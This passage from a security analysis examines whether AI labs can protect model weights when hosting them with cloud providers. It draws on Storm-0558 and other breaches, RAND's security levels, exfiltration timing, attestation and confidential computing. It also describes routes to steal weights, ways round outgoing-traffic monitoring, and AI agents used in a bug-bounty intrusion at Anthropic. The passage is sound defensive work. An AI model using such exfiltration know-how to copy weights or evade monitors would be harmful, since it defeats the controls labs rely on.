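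Amazon and Google have had serious flaws too. In 2022 the security company Orca described one in AWS Glue, an Amazon service that prepares data for analysis. Orca's researchers obtained the service's own credentials and could have used them to reach other customers' data. Amazon fixed the flaw and, after checking logs going back to the service's launch, concluded that only the researchers had used it, while Microsoft could not make a comparable claim about its stolen key.

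In 2024 another security company, Tenable, found that Google's Cloud Composer service also looked in a public library for one of its internal software packages. An attacker could have uploaded a malicious package under the same name and had Google install it in customers' environments. Google fixed the problem and knew of no attacks that had exploited it.

Both flaws show that isolation between tenants can fail at companies whose identity systems the Board admired. Neither involved a stolen signing key, and researchers reported both before any known harm. They are therefore poor evidence that Amazon or Google would have suffered the 2023 intrusion, and no evidence of how managers at those companies set priorities.

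The Cyber Safety Review Board thought the problems extended beyond Microsoft. It found that existing digital identity standards were too weak against modern attackers, and that some providers, which it did not name, had been slow to adopt better ones. The draft guidance on protecting tokens that followed is addressed to cloud providers and federal agencies in general, but it is voluntary, as KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026) explains.

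A lab can reasonably assume that any large provider could suffer an intrusion that exposes its customers, but not that every provider is as careless with its keys as Microsoft was in 2021. There is too little public evidence to rank the providers today.

### Why a short list of breaches proves little

Microsoft has more publicly known identity failures than Google or Amazon. That is an imperfect measure of whether its cloud is less safe, because an intrusion becomes public only if somebody notices it and somebody discloses it. The Board's report gives some independent support for the view that Microsoft's cloud is less safe.

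Suppose, with invented numbers, that one provider suffers four serious intrusions in five years, detects three and publishes all three. Another suffers eight, detects two and publishes one. The second provider has had twice as many intrusions as the first, but only a third as many are publicly known.

Unequal attention to the providers also distorts the count. Spies have a strong reason to attack Microsoft because it hosts the email of many governments, and its identity system is so widely used that some independent researchers specialize in studying it. Mollema had examined the faulty interface closely for years before he found the flaw. A less familiar system could contain an equally serious flaw that nobody outside the company has looked for.

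How a breach was discovered is often more informative than how many breaches a provider has had. A provider that finds intruders itself, soon after they enter, probably sees much of what happens on its network. Microsoft did badly by this measure in 2023, when a customer had to alert it, and better with Midnight Blizzard, which it detected itself. It also matters how much the provider's logs cover. Amazon had records from the whole life of the Glue service to support its report that nobody had abused the flaw there. Microsoft's similar report about Actor tokens had weaker support, because the tokens were designed without the usual logs.

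A lab can ask each provider how its last few serious intrusions were discovered, how long the intruders had been inside, and how far back its records of signing-key access go. A provider that cannot name any incidents may have very good security, or it may not be looking for intrusions.

### What AI-assisted hacking changes

All this evidence comes from a period when few experts could find a serious flaw in a cloud service, and doing so took them a lot of time. AI is changing that. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model, because of its hacking ability, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. In June the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but a less certain practical gain in finding them. Microsoft wrote in July that frontier AI can now find flaws and combine them into an attack too fast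 for human reviewers to keep up.

The actor-token flaw suggests why this could help attackers. Mollema found it by changing fields in a token one at a time and checking whether the service still accepted it. The work required deep knowledge of an obscure protocol, but each test took little effort, and CISA classifies an attack as automatable in the flaw's official record. An AI agent could try far more variations than a human researcher. If the service doesn't log the attempts, the provider has little chance of noticing them.

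Providers can give an AI system their source code, settings and network plans, which most attackers lack. Microsoft has built a system of AI agents that studies these together to find weaknesses that are dangerous only in combination, such as an old key and a missing check. Its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings, which is a low rate of false alarms, but this figure does not measure how many flaws the system missed.

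Cloud providers can also repair a flaw for all customers at once, as Microsoft did with the old interface in 2025, while ordinary software stays vulnerable until each user updates it. An AI model that improves mainly at exploiting known flaws should therefore be more dangerous to companies that run their own servers than to a well-run cloud. This advantage depends on how quickly the provider repairs flaws. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had met its target time for repairing severe cloud flaws in 72% of cases.

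Data stolen in the past may also become more valuable. Midnight Blizzard entered some of Microsoft's source code repositories in early 2024. If it copied the code, it can now use an AI model to search it for flaws on its own machines, where Microsoft can't see the activity. Microsoft can search the same code and has probably had longer to do so, but the group needs to find only one serious flaw that Microsoft has missed.

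AI helps less with the other weaknesses in these cases. Microsoft already knew the 2016 key was old, so better code review would not have led it to retire the key, and the Pentagon would not have learned from code review who was maintaining its systems. A provider with poor priorities can ignore a long list of AI-generated warnings as easily as a short list from its own engineers. If a provider has good priorities, its risk of a breach now depends on whether it can search and repair its old systems before attackers search them, and a clean record from before 2026 is weak evidence that it can.

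## What changes when the target is model weights instead of email

An intrusion that exposes mailboxes does not necessarily expose model weights, even if a lab's cloud provider has weaknesses like Microsoft's in 2023. A lab keeps its weights in a different service from its email, and a full set of weights is far larger than anything Storm-0558 is known to have downloaded.

### What the 2016 key could open

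Neither the Cyber Safety Review Board nor Wiz published evidence that the stolen key could have opened Azure's file storage or the machines customers rent there. According to Wiz's analysis, a tool that a lab had set up only for its own staff would have rejected the key.

Wiz's warning that a signing key can open any "cloud account" was about large identity providers in general and was not a finding about the 2016 key. Wiz compared these providers' keys with the ones that prove a website is genuine. A thief with Google's website key would still have to impersonate a Google server, whereas a thief with an identity provider's key could go straight to the data.

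It is still unclear whether the key could have given access to Azure's storage. According to the Board, CISA found that Microsoft's public statements did not fully explain what else the key allowed or whether Storm-0558 could have reached internal servers. Neither the Board nor Wiz reported testing the key against Azure's storage, so their silence is only weak evidence that the storage was safe.

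Attackers can also use stolen email to reach model weights indirectly. Midnight Blizzard used secrets from stolen emails to enter Microsoft's source code repositories. A lab whose engineers email each other access keys would be exposed in the same way, even if its storage service checked tokens carefully.

### Routes from a compromised provider to the weights

As the Atlantic Council put it, weights are only as secure as the weakest component of the infrastructure they depend on. An intruder inside a cloud provider could reach the weights through at least five components, and the Storm-0558 intrusion provides evidence about only some of them.

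An intruder who can forge the identity system's tokens could request the weights in an engineer's name. Storm-0558 showed that forged tokens can open customers' data at a major provider. It is only indirect evidence that they could open weights, because the storage service would also have to accept the token. The actor-token flaw of 2025 makes that more plausible. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, the flaw could have given an attacker control of a victim's Azure subscriptions, stored secrets and running programs.

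The storage that holds the files can fail even if the identity system works. In Storm-0558, the developers of Exchange Online had left out a check. The developers of a file store could make the same mistake, but nobody has shown that Azure's did. RAND cited a closer case from 2023, in which Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of its own confidential data through an Azure access token that covered more files than intended. Microsoft made that mistake as a user of cloud storage, and a lab could make it with any provider.

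An intruder with access to the control plane could give itself permission to read the weights or attach a copy of the lab's disk to its own machine. Nobody has reported that Storm-0558 entered Azure's control plane, so the case isn't evidence that this route works. But in 2021 the group searched Microsoft's internal documents for information about Azure management, which suggests it was interested in the control plane.

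A key management service holds the keys that decrypt stored files. An intruder who can use this service and copy the encrypted files can read the weights. Storm-0558 is a partial analogy, since Microsoft failed to protect one of its most powerful secrets, but that secret signed tokens and could not decrypt files. The size of the weights does not protect the decryption key, which may be only 32 bytes. RAND noted that many people consider it infeasible to leak a whole model through side channels, such as a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, but a key could leak that way. If the lab holds the keys itself, an intruder at the cloud provider will find it harder to read the weights.

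The machines that run a model have to decrypt its weights before using them. An intruder who controls such a machine could copy the weights from its memory, unless confidential computing prevents it. Storm-0558 requested email from Microsoft's services over the internet, and nobody has reported that the group took over the machines that stored the email, so the incident is not evidence for this kind of attack.

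Better evidence for this last route comes from flaws researchers have found in AI hardware and software. RAND described LeftoverLocals, a 2024 flaw that let one program read another's data, possibly including weights, from the memory of a graphics chip. In July 2025 Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit that let a program escape the container meant to isolate it. The Atlantic Council pointed out that flaws in such widely used software affect customers whichever provider they choose.

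The evidence from the email breach applies best to a lab that relies on its cloud provider's identity system to protect its weights, as in ordinary cloud hosting. We can infer little from it about a lab that has added a barrier that a forged token cannot bypass.

### The provider's signing key and the customer's own credentials

Thieves can also reach cloud data by stealing a customer's passwords, tokens or access keys. Unless the provider lost them, such a theft is the customer's failure and does not support the argument about providers. Microsoft (2026) described such a case, in which a group it calls Storm-2949 used a compromised identity at one organisation to steal data from Microsoft 365, file-hosting services and other systems.

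RAND's list of 38 ways to attack model weights separates these two kinds of theft. RAND classed Storm-0558 as a supply-chain attack, one that works through a supplier's products or services. The case would also fit RAND's category for stolen secrets that undermine a whole security system "even if that secret does not belong to the victim". One of RAND's examples in that category is the 2011 breach of DigiNotar, a company that certified the identity of websites. The attackers produced false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians.

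RAND thought that probably only very well-resourced attackers could steal secrets of this kind. Stealing a customer's credentials takes much less skill. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and other large companies partly by tricking employees. RAND also cited Google's finding that weak passwords accounted for nearly half of security incidents in its cloud customers' accounts.

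A lab is therefore more likely to lose its weights through a stolen login than through a stolen signing key, and should secure its own accounts first. Hardware security keys for employees would stop many login thefts. After losing its weights, the lab might not know whether the thief had used a stolen login or a stolen signing key, because the storage log could show an employee's name in either case.

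### How long a terabyte takes to copy

Storm-0558 downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department. Assuming an average of 100 kilobytes each, they came to about 6 gigabytes. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, nearly 170 times as much.

The copying time is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed, and a terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The last column of the table is for a compressed copy that uses half a byte per parameter. RAND advised labs to assume that a thief might take such a copy, because models compressed this way still perform reasonably well.

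| Connection speed | 1-terabyte model | Half-size copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 2.2 megabits per second | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |

Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. A thief with that much time could copy the full model at about 2.2 megabits per second, less than a typical high-definition video stream uses.

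The dates of the 2023 intrusion show how much early detection would matter. The State Department told the FBI that the intruders had been in its mailboxes from 13 June, and its staff noticed anomalies on 15 June. At the Commerce Department, the intruders had access by 6 June, and Microsoft called the department on 23 June.

Suppose attackers had copied a 1-terabyte model from each of two labs at 10 megabits per second, one on the dates of the State Department intrusion and the other on the dates of the Commerce intrusion. The lab on State's timeline would have lost about a fifth of the file if it had cut off access as soon as staff noticed something suspicious. The lab on Commerce's timeline would have lost the whole model about a week before the call notifying it of the breach. At 1 gigabit per second, both would have lost everything within hours.

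### Who can limit and watch the traffic

The large size of model weights helps defenders only if someone limits outgoing traffic and monitors what still gets through. Who can do this depends on which route the thief takes.

If the thief has taken over one of the lab's rented servers, the lab can monitor that server's traffic. Hypothetically, a server that sends customers 5,000 tokens per second, at four bytes of text per token, would normally send 160 kilobits per second. A theft at 2.2 megabits per second would increase its traffic almost fifteenfold. In a service that sends a million tokens per second from many servers, the same theft would add only 7% to the total. Monitoring each machine that holds weights is therefore much more sensitive than monitoring the whole network.

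If the thief uses a forged token instead, the storage service sends the file directly to the thief. The traffic does not pass through the lab's servers, so limits set there have no effect. The lab can configure the storage service to release files only to certain network addresses, but the provider's software has to enforce that rule.

An intruder in the control plane could remove the rule, or copy the weights to another account with the same provider and download them from there later. Only the provider could see that download, and it would have to distinguish it from other customers' large, legitimate ones.

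The 2023 case gives little reason to rely on the provider to notice a theft, since the State Department detected it before Microsoft did. The department found it through an access log, not through traffic volume. A terabyte of outgoing data would be easier to notice than a few gigabytes, but only if somebody was looking for it. Blocking traffic to suspicious countries would not have been reliable because, according to the Board, Storm-0558 sometimes used servers near its targets, probably to blend in with normal activity.

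RAND proposed physical limits for labs that need strong protection. The cables and other hardware connecting the weights to the outside world could carry only a small share of the weights' size each year, for example 5% across all connections. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12.7 kilobits per second. Copying the full model would take 20 years, and a half-size version would take 10.

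This limit would also restrict the lab's business. At four bytes per token, 12.7 kilobits per second carries only about 400 tokens of uncompressed text per second. A busy service would need either a much looser limit or many separately limited installations, each with its own copy of the weights. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work.

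RAND also suggested a software limit for researchers who need flexible access to the weights, with up to 50 accounts that could each extract 1 gigabyte a month. One researcher would need about 83 years to extract a terabyte, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could take the half-size copy in ten months. Together, the accounts could also extract far more than 1% of the weights' size per year, the total RAND gave as an example for the same kind of access, so a lab would need a combined limit as well as individual ones.

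### Differences that help or hurt a lab

A mail service has to send messages to their owner, often on several devices and while the owner is travelling, so anyone who impersonates the owner can read them too. Most people who use an AI model need only its answers and never have to see its weights. RAND proposed that even authorised researchers should normally work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and that only about 20 people should be able to make copies.

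Weights are easier to guard than email, but only if the lab knows where all the copies are. RAND warned about forgotten copies, such as versions saved during training or a researcher's temporary copy. A lab that serves customers from many data centres also has to protect the weights in each of them.

Stopping a theft partway may help a lab more than a mailbox owner, because an incomplete set of weights may not work, while even a single stolen email can be valuable. RAND was cautious about relying on this. Many models are divided into "experts", parts that specialise in different inputs, and RAND thought even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

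Once the copying is complete, a lab is worse off than an email provider. When Microsoft blocked the stolen key, it protected every message its customers sent afterwards. A lab that shuts out a thief the day after the theft protects only its future models, and the loss of the stolen model is complete and permanent.

Stolen weights also stay useful for longer than many emails. The Board believed that Storm-0558 prioritized valuable and time-sensitive information, and notes for a diplomatic visit lose much of their value after the visit. A stolen model keeps working, although it gradually becomes less competitive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reported that the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that trend continued, matching a stolen model two years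 later would take about an eighth as much computing, but a model that could help someone cause serious harm would remain just as capable of doing so.

It is unknown whether Storm-0558 would try to steal weights. Microsoft wrote on 14 July 2023 that the group had mainly targeted governments, media companies, think tanks, telecommunications firms and people connected with Taiwan or the Uyghurs. But Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the attackers behind Operation Aurora, who were known for stealing source code. This suggests that at least some people connected with the group have stolen valuable technology as well as political information.

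### Cloud providers in RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 study described five levels of security, each designed to stop more capable attackers. The higher levels place increasingly strict conditions on cloud hosting:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Conditions for cloud hosting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | An ordinary cloud service is acceptable |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | An ordinary provider's data centres are secure enough |
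| 3 | Criminal syndicates and rogue employees | A network reserved for sensitive data, and machines not shared with other customers |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Probably not feasible with an ordinary cloud service, but perhaps with a specialised one |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Not achievable by any means in 2024 |

Storm-0558 probably belongs at level 4, since the FBI considered it a highly sophisticated state-backed group. If so, RAND's framework implies that a lab that wants to withstand such groups needs more than ordinary cloud hosting. RAND based the levels on expert judgement rather than tests and described them as rough guidance.

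RAND's level 3 conditions for cloud hosting mainly protect a lab from the provider's other customers. Even a machine used only by the lab can accept a forged token if the provider's identity system controls access to it. RAND's broader level 3 rules address this risk in principle by requiring the lab to confirm that any supplier able to access sensitive material is as secure as the lab itself. The Storm-0558 case shows how hard that is to confirm from outside. Another level 3 rule bars third-party services from having access to the weights. Taken literally, it would exclude any cloud provider that can read them, although RAND allows cloud storage at the same level.

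In March 2026 the Atlantic Council warned that the shortage of AI chips may lead companies to put quick access to computing ahead of security. It also said that newer cloud companies specialising in AI might have less mature security operations than the hyperscalers. Labs that spread their work across more suppliers may therefore be less well protected at the smaller ones, although a breach there would expose fewer customers. The Council also noted that when researchers find a flaw at one provider, nobody systematically checks whether the others have it.

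Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's five security levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. A lab can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. Insights are also much smaller than weights, so limits on outgoing traffic do little to protect them. Many of a lab's insights are probably in its email, and Storm-0558 is direct evidence of the risk to those.

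## Measures that reduce a lab's reliance on its cloud provider

A lab can reduce how much it has to trust its cloud provider by using attestation, confidential computing, encryption keys that it holds itself, and limits on outgoing data. Audits, contract terms, logs and incident notices help the lab judge how far to trust the provider, but it also needs some measures that reduce its reliance because a provider can be wrong about its own security. In early 2023 Microsoft did not know that anyone had stolen its signing key, so even an honest answer from Microsoft would have falsely reassured its customers.

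### Audits, contracts and notice

An auditor could have caught part of the problem at Microsoft by asking for the creation date of every signing key still in use, which would have revealed a consumer key from 2016. Asking only whether Microsoft rotated its keys automatically might not have revealed it, because Microsoft could have truthfully answered that its enterprise system did. A review of procedures would probably not have found the missing check in the email software, because Microsoft did not know about it.

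Leading AI labs have more bargaining power than most cloud customers, since some of their contracts are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They could use it to ask for terms that address what went wrong in 2023:

- The provider regularly reports the age of every signing key that could open the lab's storage, and explains any that are overdue for replacement.
- It tells the lab about suspected intrusions within a fixed number of hours, including what it does not yet know.
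- It hands over its own records of activity on the lab's account, which the Commerce Department requested and only partly received.
- It corrects any statement about an incident within days of learning that the statement is wrong.
- If it breaks these terms, the lab can leave without paying the rest of its minimum commitment.

The other terms are hard to enforce without the last one. A contract like Anthropic's lets the lab terminate over a material breach that the provider has not fixed. A provider that had lost a signing key could argue that it fixed the breach by replacing the key, even if the lab's weights had already been stolen.

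Contracts with a cloud provider do little to prevent or reverse the theft of model weights. Compensation does not bring the weights back, and a duty to report an intrusion applies only once the provider has noticed it. To protect against failures the provider has not noticed, a lab has to keep the provider's systems from reading the weights.

### Encrypted weights and attestation

Encrypting stored files does not stop a forged token if the storage service decrypts them for anyone whose token looks valid. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a stronger design, in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach a machine that the lab has checked. (Pattern Labs, an AI security company, is now called Irregular.) The design relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a machine that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's own operating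 system cannot read its memory. It works roughly as follows:

1. The lab encrypts the weights before storing them with the provider. It keeps the decryption key in a key management system.
2. The lab and the provider agree on a small program that will load and run the model. Both inspect the source code and record a digital fingerprint of the finished program, which contains no secrets of its own.
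3. The provider starts the program in a trusted execution environment on one of its machines and copies in the encrypted weights.
4. The hardware takes its own fingerprint of the program and signs a report containing it. This report is the attestation. It also includes a public key that the program has just created, whose private half stays inside the environment.
5. The program sends the report to the key management system, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.
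6. If both are correct, the key management system encrypts the decryption key with the program's public key and sends it back. Nobody else can open it, including the provider that carries the message.
7. The program decrypts the weights inside the environment and starts answering requests.

With this design, an intruder who forges a token for the lab's storage, or who uses the control plane to copy the lab's disk, gets files they cannot read. Someone who starts an altered program on the provider's machine gets no key, because the program's fingerprint does not match.

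The lab's own key management system can also log every release of the key, so after a break-in at the provider, the lab can list the machines that received the key and look for any it does not recognise.

Limits on outgoing data also become more reliable, because they no longer depend on the provider's software. The isolated program can communicate only through one predefined channel. If the lab includes a traffic cap in the program, the attestation shows that the cap was in place when the program started.

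Encrypted files may still be worth stealing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warned of attackers who store them until they can steal the key or break the encryption. If the lab later changes its key, the old key still decrypts the stolen copy, so the lab has to destroy the old key or guard it for as long as the model matters.

The design also protects the weights only while the model is answering requests. An attacker could still steal them from an unencrypted backup or a copy left over from training.

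### Where the lab keeps the key

The provider's own key management service is the most convenient place to keep the decryption key, and it may have built-in support for checking attestations. But this option does the least to reduce how much the lab must trust the provider, because the provider has both network and physical access to the service and could bypass its rules to decrypt the weights.

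An intruder may not need to bypass the controls on an encryption key if they can change them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic gave the example of an attacker who takes over a lab's administrator account at Amazon, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits the key's access policy so that they can use the key. An attacker with a forged administrator token could do the same wherever the key service accepts such tokens. Controlling the settings of a key that the provider's software guards therefore gives a lab little assurance.

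The lab could instead run a key management system on its own machine, perhaps with a different provider. An intruder at the host could then no longer edit the policy. But the lab would have to secure the connection between the two sites, protect the keys, and check attestations correctly, and the last two are difficult to engineer. It would also have to keep the key system's administrators from logging in through the host's identity system. Otherwise, an intruder could use a forged token to get into the key system and edit the policy there.

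A third possibility is to run the key management system inside a trusted execution environment, so that the key never exists outside one. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. Some of these environments have no permanent storage, so the lab may have to keep the key in the memory of a machine that it never switches off.

For its riskiest models, a lab could also keep the key system offline and connect it only when a machine needs to load the weights. This gives attackers fewer chances to request the key, but a machine that restarts while the system is offline has to wait for it to be reconnected. Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys after an outage, and a lab whose key system causes an outage will face the same pressure to relax its rules.

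Old approvals are another weak point. If the lab replaces an approved program because of a flaw, it has to withdraw approval from the old version. Otherwise an attacker can run that version, use the flaw to take control of it, and receive the key with a valid attestation. The 2016 signing key was similarly dangerous because Microsoft's systems still accepted it after it should have been retired.

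### What the lab still has to trust

Confidential computing reduces how much a customer has to trust its cloud provider, but some trust is still required. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, lists three things a user still has to trust: AMD, the company that physically houses the machine, and the user's own program. In a cloud, the company that houses the machine usually also runs the software on it. The customer then doesn't have to trust the provider as an operator of software, but still has to trust it not to tamper with the hardware.

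The chip maker's role resembles Microsoft's in 2023. An attestation is believable because its signature leads back to the manufacturer. Someone who stole the signing key could forge attestations for unprotected machines, and a lab's key system would send them the key to the weights. Such a theft would probably be harder than the one at Microsoft if the manufacturer gives each chip its own key, but the theft of a key higher in the chain could affect a very large number of systems.

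Firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware), drivers, and the software that separates one customer's machine from another's can also have flaws. An attestation describes the software a machine loaded when it started, so it does not show whether an attacker has since exploited a bug in that software.

Somebody also has to check the attestation. Cohere, an AI developer, sells a service meant to keep customers' data from the operator of the underlying machines. Its *Confidential Computing Primer* says the company uses Intel Trust Authority for the check. Intel is independent of the cloud provider, but when the processor is also Intel's, the customer relies on one company both to build the protection and to verify it. A lab that checks the attestation itself doesn't rely on Intel for verification, but it risks making its own mistakes. Exchange Online's developers made such a mistake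 when they assumed that a library had checked the tokens for them.

Finally, the lab has to trust whoever builds the program from its source code, because an attacker who controlled that step could add a few lines that leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommended a build process that always produces an identical program from the same source code, so that the lab and the provider can each build it and compare the results.

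| Failure in the Storm-0558 case | What a lab can do | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| An old signing key stayed valid | Require regular reports on the age of keys | The provider's reports |
| Forged tokens opened customers' data | Encrypt the weights and release the key only after attestation | The chip maker, the firmware, the physical site and whoever checks the attestation |
| One service accepted the wrong kind of key | Run the key system outside the provider, with a separate login | The lab's own engineers and key system |
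| Victims could not see earlier access | Log every release of the decryption key, and copy storage logs elsewhere | The provider, for the completeness of the storage logs |
| Data left without the provider noticing | Cap outgoing traffic in the attested program | The program's code and the hardware that isolates it |
| The provider's explanation was wrong | Require prompt corrections, with a right to leave | The provider's candour |

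### Attacks with physical access

In 2025, several research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these hardware protections. A team at KU Leuven in Belgium did so with equipment that cost less than 50 euros. Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for an attack the team published in 2024, but the underlying hardware was still vulnerable to the new one. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere then extended a similar attack to Intel's newer processors.

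Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that the company considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, meaning that it never promised to protect against them. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that such hardware is supposed to protect against.

Who is right depends on the attacker. Storm-0558 worked remotely over the internet, and a group like that gains nothing from an attack that requires opening a server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that such attacks are also harder to carry out in a cloud provider's tightly guarded data centres. The 2025 results therefore change little for a lab worried about outside intruders.

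These attacks matter far more to a lab that worries about the provider's management or a technician with authorized access to the machines. Confidential computing was supposed to make such people's access harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic noted that RAND's two highest security levels call for hardware that resists physical attacks. The chips these researchers broke do not meet that requirement, and according to *TEE Anchor*, fixing them means changing the processor itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, describes a trend among chip makers toward designs that lose very little speed, even if they give up resistance to physical attacks.

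The survey also describes recent work that adds evidence of a machine's location to its attestation, by showing that the machine is a particular registered one in a secured data centre. This should prevent someone from running the lab's program on a server elsewhere, but it does not protect against the people who run the data centre.

### Amazon's Nitro design

Amazon designed its servers, which it calls the Nitro System, to limit what its own staff can do. It states that nobody, however senior, can log in to these servers or read the memory of a customer's machine. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customers' data, and the system logs their use. These limits make rare faults harder to diagnose, because engineers cannot examine the affected server directly and have to reproduce the problem with the customer on separate hardware.

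Outside support for the claim comes mainly from NCC Group, a British security consultancy that Amazon hired in the last quarter of 2022 to review the architecture. Redford (2023) announced the result the following May in *Public Report*. According to a summary from AWS, NCC Group found no gaps "as a matter of design" that would compromise Amazon's claims. It agreed that Amazon's employees have no way to log in to the servers and that no administrative command can reach customers' content there.

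This is better evidence than most providers' assurances, because a named firm examined specific statements and put its reputation behind them. But Amazon commissioned the review, which is four years old. The review dealt with the design, so it cannot show that every server still matches it. Amazon has also written the restriction into its service terms, so a customer could enforce it in court.

Amazon has since applied mathematical proof to part of the system. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to customers' memory, and a proof that it keeps customers' machines separate from one another and from Amazon's staff. The proof covers the main steps of starting, running and shutting down a machine. It assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler, which translates the component's source code, work correctly. Amazon plans to let third parties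 inspect the code and the proof.

The component runs on servers with Graviton5, one of Amazon's general-purpose processors, so a lab that keeps its weights on other types of server cannot rely on the proof.

Nitro addresses the danger from Amazon's employees, on which the Storm-0558 case offers little evidence. It would not stop an intruder with a forged token, because the intruder would appear to be the customer. The control plane also remains a risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic noted that people with access to a provider's control plane can typically duplicate or reconfigure customers' services. Amazon designs and operates the Nitro hardware and is responsible for its attestations, so Nitro gives a lab less protection from Amazon as a company than an arrangement in which someone else makes the chip and holds the key.

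### What is available for large models, and how much speed it costs

Large models run on specialised chips separate from a machine's main processor, so the protection has to cover those chips and the connections to them. Nvidia's recent graphics chips support this, and earlier generations lost little speed with the protection on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites a loss of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

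Two groups have tested Nvidia's current Blackwell generation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran each task with confidential computing on and off, on a server with eight B200 chips. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran similar tests on a server with eight of the faster B300 chips.

| Test | Loss of speed | Extra machines needed to make up for it |
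|---|---|---|
| Running a model on B200 chips, well configured | 1–3% | 1–3% |
| Training a model on B200 chips | 10–13% | 11–15% |
| Running a model on B300 chips, before improvements | 13–27% | 15–37% |
| Running a model on B200 chips, poorly configured | 30–40% | 43–67% |

The chips calculate as fast as before. The delay comes from moving data between the main processor and the graphics chip, because every transfer must pass through an encrypted channel. On the B300 server, Yin and Wang measured a drop from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second when one program sent data to the chip. Ordinary software makes the delay worse because it sends many small transfers and is designed to overlap them, which the encrypted channel does not allow.

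Much of the loss is therefore a software problem. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the lost speed in one of Yin and Wang's tests. A loader they wrote cut the time to load a model with about 120 billion parameters from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds. They ran most tests only once, so their figures are better evidence of large effects than of small differences. All four researchers work at companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing.

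With a slowdown of 1–3%, speed is no longer a good reason for a lab to leave its weights unprotected while serving customers. Protecting them during training is more expensive. If the figures for one server held for its whole operation, a lab that spends $10 billion on computing for training would need roughly another $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion to do the same work.

These results may not hold across many servers, because both groups tested single servers. One server is enough to run some very large models. Eight B200 chips have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, so a 1-terabyte model would fit, with some room left for customers' requests. But training a leading model takes thousands of chips in many servers that constantly exchange data. Asad and Grunseid explained that protecting transfers between servers is harder but did not measure the overhead, and Yin and Wang left it to future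 work, so the overhead of confidential training at that scale is unknown.

Attestation is also incomplete on shared B300 servers. The provider can divide the chips in one server among several customers, and its own software controls the switches that connect the chips. Yin and Wang found that a customer cannot yet verify that software or the routes it has set up. A lab can avoid sharing by renting the whole server, but the provider still controls the switches.

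elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, written after November 2025, says that Google's own AI chips, TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing. Anthropic runs its models on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia chips. If Google hasn't added support since then, a lab that uses this mix can't protect every copy of its models in the same way.

Products for ordinary customers are arriving faster. Google Cloud offers tools that let a customer's software encrypt its prompts so that only an attested program can read them. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a similar service that denies the infrastructure provider access. These products are mainly meant to protect customers' data, but labs benefit too. As *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues, if the weights are decrypted only inside the same protected boundary, stealing them requires breaking the protections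 that guard customers' prompts.

### Self-run data centres and smaller providers

A lab could also leave the large cloud providers and run its own data centres, but it might end up less secure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft employ large security teams, see attacks on many customers at once, and can fund projects such as a mathematical proof of their isolation software. The lab would no longer depend on another company's signing keys, but it would have to build its own identity system and control plane and guard them against the same state-backed groups.

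An incident at Anthropic in October 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic under its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who find flaws. According to Anthropic, they spent several days attacking its own software without success. They then turned to business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours.

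*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a draft report in which Cathedral listed access to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Some of those messages were about advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

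Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications of its findings and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. Both companies have an interest in how serious the findings appear, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic's own security is in question. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the report for the Washington Post and thought the researchers had found significant problems. He thought that managing outside software is hard for everyone, but that Anthropic could have done it better.

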